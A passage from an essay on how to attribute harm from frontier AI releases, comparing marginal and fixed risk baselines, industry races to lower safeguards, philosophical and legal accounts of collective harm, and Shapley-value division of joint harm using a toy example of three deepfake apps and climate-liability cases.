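The limit still does some good, because it blocks a sudden jump and requires the firm to run another round of tests for every extra release. But to slow the total's growth, the regulator has to limit the combined increase from all firms over a given period. A limit of half an attack per firm per month would cut the year's increase to 60, but ten more firms entering the market would bring it back to 120.

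The total grows faster still if the limit is a percentage, because each release's allowance grows with the total. If each release may add 1% of the current total instead of one attack, the expected number after 120 releases is about 330 instead of 220. This is one way to get the exponential growth that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for another reason, which is that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

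Some proposals build a moving baseline into the rules for testing. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an open model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets only light-touch measures. A developer could therefore move a model from the strictest category to the lightest without changing it, by waiting for closed models to improve. That would be reasonable if the closed models had already made the same capability available to everyone, but if their safeguards work, the open release would be the first to do so. According to the framework, a comparison at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm may follow.

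### Safeguards that follow the weakest rival

The ten firms in the example never react to one another. When companies do react, a moving baseline can also weaken safeguards, and the competitor clauses give them a formal way to do so. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company drops its safeguards and others follow to avoid falling behind, so the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for the industry.

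A race to lower safeguards is hard to reverse. If nine companies have lowered theirs after the first did, and the first then decides to restore its own, an attacker can still turn to any of the other nine, so the restored safeguards would prevent very little. Each company can therefore justify keeping its safeguards low by the same calculation it used to justify lowering them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers what happens if companies include in the baseline the risk from systems they expect their competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, even if none has done so yet. A fixed baseline avoids this circularity because a company's test result doesn't depend on what it expects of its rivals.

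When the baseline moves, companies can also adopt another company's decision without its reasons. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta may accept weaker safeguards because it weighs benefits, and that companies which measure their own models against Meta's may then weaken their own safeguards. Those companies treat a risk that Meta accepted for some benefit as part of the existing level of risk.

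At least one outside review has penalized this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance because version 3.0 of the company's framework allowed marginal comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

The Frontier Model Forum replies that a static standard could handicap a developer whose rivals have weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to one without industry-wide or international rules. This repeats Anthropic's collective-action argument, which has some merit. A company that adopts a fixed baseline alone drops out of the race while its rivals continue. The Forum suggests that developers could instead commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. That would stop any one company from falling below the norm,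 but a company outside the agreement could still lower the norm itself.

### Estimating harm in a world without AI

Researchers have begun to estimate numbers for a fixed baseline for some harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) summarises a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025. Modellers choose representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of steps, with a quantity to estimate at every step. They establish what these quantities would be without AI, then use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how AI changes them. They combine the results statistically into an overall estimate of risk. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine models of cyber risk, also in 2025.

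One simplified scenario in Ziosi and colleagues' paper concerns criminals who attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI can help them to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. With invented numbers, the calculation might run like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
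| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 4% | 5% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $8 million | $18 million |

The harm attributed to AI is the difference, $10 million a year. The table shows that most of this increase comes from extra attempts, not a higher success rate, so a test that only measured how much AI helps a single attack would miss most of the harm.

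The risk in a world without AI is easier to estimate for some harms than for others. Ransomware is older than modern AI, so modellers can start from how often attacks occurred and succeeded before. There is no such record for attacks with newly designed pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers often base their estimates on past component failures, whereas estimates for frontier AI, where they exist, often come from experts. Ziosi and colleagues accept that expert judgement may be needed for rare and severe events where data is missing, but say that its limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

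An error in the baseline can make the loss attributed to AI too high or too low. Suppose the true success rate without AI was 6% instead of 4%, so that the loss without AI would have been $12 million. If the $18 million is an observed loss, AI accounts for only $6 million of it. But if the modellers are forecasting, and estimated that AI raises the success rate by a quarter, they would apply that increase to the 6% rate, forecast a loss of $27 million and attribute $15 million of it to AI.

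### What goes wrong with a fixed date

A baseline fixed at a particular date becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats change over time, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, more businesses may move online, or defences may improve. An analyst who simply subtracts the 2023 figure makes the before-and-after mistake from the phone-scam example.

The remedy is to let everything except AI change, as Anthropic partly did in its 2023 footnote. But the baseline must then be estimated rather than observed. If analysts count 220 cyberattacks in 2028, and experts estimate that there would have been between 80 and 150 without AI, the number attributable to AI could be anywhere from 70 to 140. The estimate also gets harder to make over time, because fewer people will remember how the work was done without AI. Some of the better defences may themselves depend on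 AI, so an estimate of 2028 without AI would have to exclude them too.

A regulator who acts on the fixed comparison can also be unfair to whoever comes last. Say she sets a ceiling of 160 expected attacks. The first sixty releases pass and the sixty-first fails, although it adds as much as each of the others. Its developer can fairly complain that it has to answer for 61 extra attacks when withdrawing its release would prevent only one. If the ceiling applies only to that developer, the total keeps rising. The developer's complaint is about who has to bear the remedy, and it doesn't show that the measurement is wrong, because the industry really is at its limit.

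Another problem is that developers usually test one model at a time. When a developer measures what its model adds to the tools of 2023, it finds the model's first-in contribution, not the industry's joint harm. In the town, the results of three such tests would add up to 180 units, more than twice the actual harm. Separate tests can also understate harm, because two models that are dangerous only in combination would each score zero and pass.

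Whether such tests reveal accumulation depends on why the total is rising. If every new model can do everything its predecessors could and slightly more, testing the 120th model alone against 2023 will show the whole increase of 120. If each release enables a different kind of attack, the same test will show an increase of one. It can also miss growth from wider use. Williams and colleagues expect accident risks, such as harmful health advice, to grow with the number of people exposed, which testing a single model does not measure. Tracking the total therefore requires industry-wide figures on incidents and usage as well as tests of each new model.

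### Reporting both figures

Defenders of the fixed baseline can accept most of these points if they use it only to monitor the total and use the marginal comparison to decide on individual releases. After a year in the ten-firm example, a developer would report that its latest model adds one expected attack a year and that the industry as a whole now adds 120.

I think this reply succeeds, but a total that no single decision depends on is easy to ignore. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation matters most here, because tracking the total is of little use unless people have agreed beforehand what to do when it reaches a given level.

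To be comparable, the two figures would have to cover the same kind of harm, in the same units and for the same people. Developers would have to say what the fixed baseline contains, including whether their own earlier models are in it. Evaluators would need to keep old tests, and ideally old models, because a score from 2023 is hard to compare with a score from a different test in 2026. Whenever analysts revise their estimate of the world without AI, they should publish the old estimate next to the new one. Otherwise, the revision could hide part of the increase in harm.

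Anthropic's current policy covers part of this. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report that analyses the absolute risk remaining from each threat after its safeguards. It has to add a comparison with competitors only when it relies on a marginal argument. But these reports cover one company, and somebody still has to estimate the total risk for the industry. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring risk in a way that allows comparison across approaches and reflects accumulation across the industry as an open problem. They class it as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus. That seems optimistic, given that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of the companies that would have to implement such measurements, still calls the choice of baseline an open question.

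## Holding each contributor answerable for harm done jointly

Comparing the town with a world without the apps shows that the three apps together do 80 units of harm to the neighbours. It doesn't show who should answer for that harm, and each operator can still say that closing her own app would have spared the neighbours only 5 units. On the third position, her claim is true but doesn't clear her, because a contributor can be answerable for harm that a group does even if the harm would have been just as bad without her.

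The best-known defence of this view is the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made the victim worse off, so judging each act separately implies that neither did wrong. Parfit finds this absurd and proposes that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

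### The harmless torturers

In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, all the torturers would have become innocent by changing their method.

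Parfit considers two explanations of what the torturers do wrong. The first is that each torturer's act causes a thousand tiny increases in pain, spread over a thousand victims, which add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. The second is that he belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering.

These explanations lead to different conclusions if only one torturer acts. Suppose the victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred turns would produce, and he presses his button once. He does as much wrong as when the other torturers also act if wrongness depends on the total effect of his act, but no wrong if it depends on membership of a group, because he is acting alone. Parfit was inclined to condemn him but knew many people who wouldn't, so he preferred the less controversial explanation, which appeals to the group.

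A person who drives to work instead of taking the bus may delay a hundred others by twenty seconds each. Nobody would complain about so short a delay, but the total is over half an hour, which may be far more than the driver saves. An AI system with millions of users can have effects of this kind, and an auditor who ignored every effect too small for one person to notice could miss most of the harm.

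### Expected harm instead of group duties

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that appealing to groups can solve the problem. A group may have a duty to act differently, but each person is only a member of the group, not the group itself. If the members don't inherit the group's duty, none of them has done wrong. If they do inherit it, someone has to explain what a member should do when that duty conflicts with her individual duties.

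Kagan would rather judge each act by its expected harm. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and adds a crate each time he has sold another 25. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, he orders two crates, and he would have done the same if they had bought 66. But if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, any one customer who stayed away would have spared a whole crate. A customer who has no idea what the total will be therefore causes an expected harm of

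$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times 25 + \tfrac{24}{25} \times 0 = 1$$

chicken's suffering, as if the butcher had ordered one bird just for her.

The torturers seem to escape this argument because none of them has any chance of making a perceptible difference. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. The victim says he is in no pain when every switch is off and in agony when all of them are on, so at some point in between, turning on one more switch must change his answer. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues similarly about joint harms in general. Either many contributions each do a little harm or a few trigger a great deal, and the expected harm is about the same either way.

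Kagan's answer works well for people who don't know whether their act will matter, but only if their chance of making a difference is about as large as he assumes. If the butcher always has a few unsold birds to throw away, that chance may be much lower than 1 in 25. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* rejects Kagan's argument, along with Parfit's and several others, even for everyday choices. Kagan also accepts that he has no objection when people know their act will change nothing. On his view, a customer who learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today may as well buy the 67th.

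Parfit himself soon gave up the group principle. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that he had been wrong to think that we ever need to appeal to what groups do. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing a man, which is enough to condemn him. If they had agreed to shoot, each was already at fault for making it more likely that the other would shoot. He had also found that he couldn't say who belonged to a harmful group without first asking what each person's act did.

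Julia Nefsky, who published a reply to Kagan, raises the same difficulty in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. She asks why a torturer whose switch makes no difference to the pain should count as one of the people who caused it. She imagines a man called Small, an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old, whose friends are pushing a car up a hill. His pushing wouldn't move the car faster or make the work easier for the others, so it is hard to see how pushing could be his fair share of the task.

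Nefsky does not conclude that people may contribute to joint harms as they please. If thousands of people as weak as Small could move the car together, she thinks each of them would have a reason to push. But she objects that pointing to the group doesn't explain that reason. A defender of the third position has to show how an act can play a real part in producing an outcome that would have been the same without it.

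### How the law treats redundant causes

Courts face a version of Nefsky's question when they decide whether a defendant caused a loss. They normally use the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a loss only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is the legal form of the marginal comparison, and it fails in the same cases. In the asbestos case from Williams and colleagues, where exposure at any two of the five mines was enough, no mine counts as a cause under the test, so the worker recovers nothing.

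The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, saw that a test of necessity "must break down altogether" in such cases unless lawyers also ask which conditions were sufficient. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed this idea into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. Under this test, conduct counts as a cause if some set of conditions actually present, including the conduct, was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it.

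The exposures at the first and second mines form such a set, because together they were enough to cause the cancer and neither was enough alone. The five mines form ten such pairs, and each mine belongs to four of them. Each mine is therefore a cause of the illness, although the worker would have become ill without it. This partly answers Nefsky, because it describes a part that an act can play without changing the outcome, but it doesn't show that playing such a part is wrong.

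Under a different standard, common in American courts, conduct counts as a cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in bringing it about. The classic example is two fires that merge before they reach a house, each large enough to burn it down alone. Whoever started either fire can be liable. The same reasoning applies to the mines, but judges and juries must decide what counts as substantial.

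Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face liability where courts drop the but-for test and several models contribute to harming one person, for instance through sexual images made without consent. Suppose three harassers in the town each use a different app to make a fake of the same teacher, and any two of the fakes would have cost her her job. Each app's operator can truthfully say that she would have lost her job without its app. Under the NESS test, all three apps are causes, for the same reason the mines are.

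The test can also be applied to the town's total, one level of harm at a time:

| Harm to the neighbours | Apps that are enough to produce it | Would it still occur if one of the three closed? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60 | Any one | Yes |
| At least 75 | Any two | Yes |
| The full 80 | All three | No |

One app is responsible for only the last 5 units under the but-for test, but under the NESS test each app belongs to a sufficient set at every level, including the set of three apps that produces the full 80 units.

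The NESS test doesn't make every app a cause of every fake. It excludes the second app, the harasser's fallback, as a cause of the fake made at noon. Nobody asked that app for the fake, so it wasn't part of any set of actual conditions sufficient to produce the image. This improves on asking which apps would have to be missing to prevent the fake, because the answer to that question includes the idle second app.

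### Who counts as a contributor

Very small contributions are a problem for the NESS test because the verdict can depend on how finely the conditions are divided. Suppose an illness takes 100 units of asbestos dust, and a worker breathed in 60 at each of two mines and 1 at a third. If each mine's exposure counts as a single condition, the third mine is not a cause, because the first two were enough together and neither would have been enough with only the third. But if the second mine's dust can be divided, 39 of its units can be combined with the first mine's 60 and the third mine's 1 to make exactly 100. The third mine's unit is necessary to that set, so the third mine counts as a cause.

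The substantial-factor standard lets a court dismiss the third mine as too minor, but it sets no numerical threshold. If the threshold were a percentage of the harm, such as 1%, a thousand torturers who each supplied 0.1% would all escape liability. Parfit's first explanation suggests that a better measure is the total harm one contributor imposes on everybody. An app that adds 0.1% to the distress of a million people may matter more than one that doubles the distress of ten.

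The tests also implicate people who seem to have little to do with the harm. The apps need electricity to make fakes, so the NESS test counts the power company as a cause too. To exclude bystanders, Parfit originally defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But if the power company could have cut off all three apps, it alone is the smallest such group, which, even more oddly, excludes the three operators. Parfit also saw that there may be no single smallest group, as when five rescuers stand on a platform that needs only four.

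Courts can avoid blaming the power company by asking about fault as well as causation. Parfit's principle for the torturers likewise covers only people who know the facts and believe that enough others will join in. It excludes a power company that knows nothing about the fakes, but it might cover a hosting company that has received a hundred complaints about them. So an analyst can't determine who is answerable from a table of harms alone, even a complete one.

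Other philosophers draw the boundary differently. Christopher Kutz, whose account Nefsky discusses, holds that people act together when each intends to do a part in a common project. That could cover two companies that build a model together, but three apps competing for the same customers have no common project. Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness. If the companies behind two of the apps paid for filters against fakes and the third company left this work to them, the third would not be doing its fair share. But this kind of fairness gives no company a reason to be the first to pay for filters, and none in the town has done so.

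### "Everyone else is doing it"

Few people would accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering others. Even if offenders had to answer only for the harm they add, the excuse would often fail, because one more offender often makes things a good deal worse. A virus laboratory with poor security can't excuse itself by pointing to an equally careless one, because when each risk is small, the second laboratory adds nearly as much risk as it would alone. Similarly, a developer may be wrong to claim that its model adds nothing to the risk of misuse when a rival's model is riskier. Williams and colleagues point out that would-be attackers may not know the riskier model exists, or may find it hard to switch to it.

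The excuse is stronger when the harm is certain. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is determined to bring about a collective harm, and will succeed whatever one person does, it is sensible to let that person off, since the fault lies with the others.

Stopping alone can even make things worse. Parfit compares these situations to a landscape in which higher ground stands for better outcomes. In a flat valley, a person who changes course alone makes things neither better nor worse. She should still do so if there is any chance that enough others will too, since she has nothing to lose. On a lower peak, anyone who moves alone goes downhill, even though the group could reach a higher summit by moving together. The three apps are on a lower peak, because the town is worse off if one closes but better off if all three do. According to Anthropic's collective-action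 argument, the AI industry is in the same kind of position.

An operator in that position may have good reason to stay, but she has other options besides staying or leaving. Parfit says that someone who has done the best she can by herself should also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better, and that if she could persuade the group to do so, she ought to. One method he describes is a conditional promise, in which each person promises to act if all the others make the same promise. He thought that large groups would rarely all agree, but the town has only three operators. An operator who signs such a promise takes little risk, because she doesn't have to close until the other two have signed. If she refuses, it is hard to believe that her rivals are the only reason she stays open.

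An example from Parfit helps to test such claims. A poisoner has given a man something that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person can save a stranger's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do it. He does not count this person among those who harmed the man, because the second person would not have acted if the man had not been poisoned. If the second person had intended to kill the man anyway, he would share responsibility with the poisoner.

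A developer could defend itself along these lines if it builds a dangerous model only because careless rivals have made the danger unavoidable, and if its own work reduces that danger. The defence fails if the developer would have built the same model without rivals. It also fails for two developers who each cite the other as their only reason for continuing. If both are telling the truth, either could end the race by stopping, because the other would then stop too, so each is answerable even by the but-for test. With three such developers, any two could end the race by both stopping.

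Even when an operator is right to keep her app open, she may owe something to the people it harms. Kutz gives the example of two friends on a picnic, one of whom spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it while the other is fetching drinks. The second friend has done nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he owes the gardener an apology or some help with the cost, because the two were having the picnic together. Rival operators are not acting together in this way. But an operator who keeps her app open knows more than the friend did, since she can expect people to use it to make fakes, and she earns money from it. That is a fair reason to ask her to contribute to the neighbours' losses, even if closing the app would have done little to help them.

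## Dividing a joint harm into shares that add up

If all three operators owe the neighbours something, someone has to work out how much each pays. On the fourth position, analysts measure the joint harm, which is 80 units in the town, and then divide it into shares that add up to 80. They need a rule for dividing it because harms measured one contributor at a time usually add up to a different total.

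### Why separate charges miss the total

If we attribute to each cause the harm that removing it alone would prevent, the total is too low when the causes can replace one another. Closing any one app spares the neighbours 5 units, so the figures for the three apps add up to only 15. The total is too high when the causes need one another. Suppose 100 people in a city lose money to phone fraud in one year. In 80 of these cases the criminals needed both an AI model that wrote a script and another that cloned a relative's voice, and in the other 20 they used neither. Removing either model would prevent the same 80 frauds, so an official who added the two figures would double count them and attribute 160 frauds to the tools in a city that had only 100.

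Epidemiologists have the same problem with attributable fractions. The attributable fraction of a cause is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate it with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
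| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases. If they didn't smoke, they would have 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. If they didn't drink, they would have 4, so alcohol accounts for 8, or 67%. Of the 12 cases, 1 would occur anyway, smoking alone adds 3, drinking alone adds 2, and the other 6 occur only in people who do both. Each fraction includes all 6 of those cases, so the two add up to 142%.

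According to Rothman and Greenland, the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. They describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Their objection fails because one cancer can have several causes. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it argued that careless banks account for 60% of fraud and careless phone companies for 40%, so nothing remains for its model.

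The only way to learn what several causes do together is to remove them together. In an invented example from Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023), removing either hepatitis C or smoking alone prevents 60% of deaths, but removing both prevents 80%.

Claims that different parties are each responsible for the same harm can all be true. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins the votes of two out of three judges. The debater and those two judges are each responsible for the victory, since any one of them could have prevented it. It is a mistake to add up the three claims as if there had been three victories.

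### Output, market share and the cause on record

A simple way to make shares add up is to divide the harm in proportion to size or output, but someone must choose what to measure. Suppose one of the town's apps has half the users but makes only a tenth of the harmful fakes, because its filters work well. Its share is 40 units if the council divides the harm by number of users and 8 if it divides by number of fakes. Both methods distribute all 80 units, but only the second rewards the operator for its filters.

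In some climate lawsuits, plaintiffs divide the damage among companies in proportion to their emissions. Speeki's *The science that can name you*, an introduction for business leaders, describes the Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya's claim against the German energy company RWE. He argued that a company with 0.47% of global industrial emissions is responsible for 0.47% of the damage from climate change. According to Speeki, a German court accepted this as a valid legal basis in 2025, although his claim failed for lack of evidence.

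Courts have also divided liability by market share when nobody could trace an injury to one company. The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't tell which had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for her damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

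The court expected that, over many such cases, a company with a tenth of the market would pay for roughly the harm that its own pills had done. Market share is therefore a substitute for missing evidence about who made which pill. It doesn't measure what would have changed if one company had stopped selling DES, since doctors could have prescribed a rival's version. The rule may suit fakes that nobody can trace to an app, but a court that used market shares when the apps' logs show which app made each fake would be ignoring better evidence.

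With good logs, an analyst can assign every fake to the app that made it. The Global Burden of Disease study similarly assigns each unit of lost health to a single cause, so that the shares add up to the total. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that removing a cause would reduce lost health by exactly its assigned share only if all the causes were independent, which they rarely are. The apps aren't independent either. From the logs, an analyst might assign 27 units of harm to an app whose closure would spare the neighbours only 5, because most of its misusers would switch to other apps.

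### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule that uses every comparison in which one contributor joins a group of others. Imagine the apps arriving in town one at a time and charge each one with the harm it adds on arrival. Then repeat this for every possible order of arrival and take each app's average. In symbols, the share of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

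$N$ is the set of all $n$ contributors, $S$ is any group that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the harm that would occur if only the members of $S$ were active. The bracketed term is the harm $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

In the town, each app arrives first, second and third equally often, so

$$\text{harm} = \frac{60+15+5}{3} \approx 26.7 \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{40+12+8}{3} = 20$$

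Each app's net share is about −6.7, and the three shares add up to the town's total of −20. Unlike the operator who claimed +35, an analyst who uses this method measures benefit and harm against the same counterfactual worlds.

Because the apps are alike, dividing by three would have given the same answer. The smokers and drinkers are a better illustration. Smoking adds 3 cases if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6. Alcohol adds 2 or 8, so its share is 5. The shares add up to 11, which is every case except the one that would have occurred anyway. Each share includes half of the 6 cases that need both smoking and alcohol. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) applies this averaging to heart and circulatory disease, removing risk factors in every possible order.

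The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. The shares add up to the joint harm.
2. Two contributors pay the same if they would add the same harm to every group.
3. A contributor that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
4. Dividing two harms separately and adding up each contributor's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined harm.

The third condition doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, suggests that it does. Splitting the harm equally among the three apps and the local bakery meets the other three conditions but violates the third by assigning the bakery a share.

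AI researchers already use the rule to explain risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the change in risk from AI among the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, their chance of success and the damage per attack. Because these factors multiply together, the paper uses their logarithms, which can be added. In the invented ransomware table, where losses rose from $8 million to $18 million, extra attempts would account for about 50% of the change, higher success rates for 28% and extra criminal groups for 22%. Murray and colleagues find no factor that consistently drives the change across their nine cyberattack models.

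Charging companies this way takes far more information. An analyst needs to know the harm for every possible combination of contributors, including many that have never existed. Three apps form eight combinations, counting the one with no apps, and twenty form more than a million. Researchers can sample the combinations to save computing time, but they still have to estimate what would have happened in each one they sample.

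The Shapley value can also assign harm to someone who did nothing. Either app could have made the harasser's noon fake, so each gets half the harm, although the harasser used only one. Sempere accepts this kind of result for credit. In one example, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and a government department would have spent $500,000 on them if the charity hadn't. The charity gets $750,000 of the credit, and the department gets $250,000 for money it never spent. A court would hardly make the second app's operator pay for a fake that the other app produced.

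### What fossil fuel companies owe

The choice of rule can make a large difference to the losses attributed to each party. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate how much economic loss from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 is attributable to each of 111 fossil fuel producers. They simulate the climate with all emissions and again without one company's, then convert the difference in heat into lost income. They chose this marginal comparison because courts often apply the but-for test.

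The separate charges for the five largest emitters total $9.4 trillion, close to the roughly $9 trillion in losses that removing all five together would avoid. The charges nearly add up because losses rise almost in proportion to emissions. Each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion, whoever else is emitting. The apps' separate charges don't add up this way because the apps compete for the same misusers.

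Even here, two rules can give different charges. Between 1920 and 2020, Saudi Aramco's carbon dioxide emissions, including those from burning the fuel it sold, were about 17% higher than Chevron's. Under the marginal comparison, Saudi Aramco's charge is $2.05 trillion, less than 4% higher than Chevron's $1.98 trillion. If a court instead divided the combined $4.03 trillion in proportion to emissions, roughly $120 billion would move from Chevron to Saudi Aramco. Callahan and Mankin stress that the timing of emissions matters as well as the amount.

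The starting date matters more. For a company with 5% of global emissions, the losses come to:

| Count emissions from | Why start there | Losses charged |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Start of the full record | $4.2 trillion |
| 1977 | ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming | $3.3 trillion |
| 1990 | Scientific consensus was forming | $2.5 trillion |

Under the later dates, earlier emissions count as nobody's responsibility, or at least not this company's. The reasons for choosing a later date, such as what companies knew at the time, concern fault and not the size of the effect. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of date to lawyers, judges and juries. They also warn that courts may be reluctant to replace the but-for test with proportional shares, and that some jurisdictions have limited market-share liability.

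### When the larger share is the worse choice

Sempere wanted to use Shapley values for decisions as well as credit. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can and often judge a donation by what would have happened without it. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a $1,000 project worth 10. If they choose the joint project, each can truthfully claim all 15 units, because the project needs both donations. Donors who wanted the largest counterfactual impact might therefore choose it, although the separate projects are worth 20 in total. Donors who wanted the largest Shapley value would choose the separate projects, which give them 10 each instead of 7.5.

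But suppose Bob has already committed his money to the joint project. Alice can complete it, for a total of 15 units, or fund her own project, for a total of 10, and leave his money wasted. Her own project still gives her the larger share, 10, but choosing it would leave the world 5 units worse off than completing the joint one.

Parfit described this mistake in 1984 with an example involving two rescues. A hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise them in a lift. A fifth person could join the four or save ten other people by herself. If she joins, her share of the rescue is 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the four don't need her, so if she joins them, the ten others die and no more miners are saved.

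In the other version, only four people are available, and one of them could instead save fifty lives elsewhere. Her share of the miners' rescue is only 25 lives, so if she compares shares she goes elsewhere, the lift stays down and a hundred people die. If she had joined the rescue, fifty would have died. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* uses this case as a counterexample to the view that each person produces only a share of a joint benefit. It holds that a donor can be counterfactually responsible for saving a whole life, even if other people are also responsible for saving it.

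The case also counts against Sempere's claim that people who each pursue the largest Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. The other three rescuers have no better option, so they go to the platform. Each of the four pursues their largest share, and together they save fifty people when they could have saved a hundred.

A defender can fix the calculation by including what each person could do elsewhere, as Sempere does in some of his charity examples. The fourth rescuer's share of saving the miners then rises to 62.5 lives, more than the 50 she could save elsewhere, so she joins. But this calculation starts from the most lives each possible group could save, so whoever does it has already found the best plan before working out anyone's share.

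Parfit's different repair was to adjust a person's share for that person's effect on everybody else's shares. It works, but the result is just the marginal contribution. In the town, the third app's share of the harm is 26.7 units. Without it, the other two apps would each have a share of 37.5, so its presence reduces their shares by a total of 21.7. Subtracting 21.7 from 26.7 leaves 5, which is the harm the neighbours would avoid if the app closed.

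An operator who closed her app because its net share was −6.7 would move the town from −20 to −23, the worst outcome in the table. If her two rivals followed the same rule and then closed theirs, the town would reach zero, the best outcome. *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, a forum post, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. But each operator in the town still needs to find out whether the others will cooperate.

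### Who is on the list

Every share also depends on who counts as a contributor. Take the town when it had one app and 60 units of harm. Suppose all of this harm required four contributors: a company that developed the image model, a company that made the app, people who misused it and a platform where they posted the fakes. Each of the four then has a Shapley value of 15.

| List of contributors | Developer | App maker | Misusers | Platform |
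|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Misusers left out | 20 | 20 | – | 20 |
| App maker counted as three companies, all necessary | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer and app maker merged | 20 together | | 20 | 20 |

Everyone in the table behaves the same way in every row. If the developer and the app maker merge, their combined bill falls from 30 to 20, and the misusers and the platform pay the difference. If the app maker splits into three companies, each necessary for the harm, its total bill doubles. Adding the power company, which was also necessary, would reduce each of the original four shares to 12.

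Splitting one contributor into several doesn't always change the other contributors' shares. If thirty misusers each caused 2 separate units of harm, an analyst could list them individually. Each would have a share of 0.5, their shares would still total 15, and the companies' shares would stay the same.

A merger between competitors can lower or raise their combined share of the harm. If two of the town's three apps came under one owner and both kept running, their combined share would fall from 53.3 to 47.5, and the third app's share would rise from 26.7 to 32.5 although its operator had changed nothing. In the teacher's case, three apps each made one fake, and any two fakes would have cost her her job. A merger of two of those operators would raise their combined share from two-thirds to the whole, because their two fakes were enough without the third.

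Sempere found the same effect with credit. In his invented example, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that sends reminders raises the number by 500,000. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but for about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

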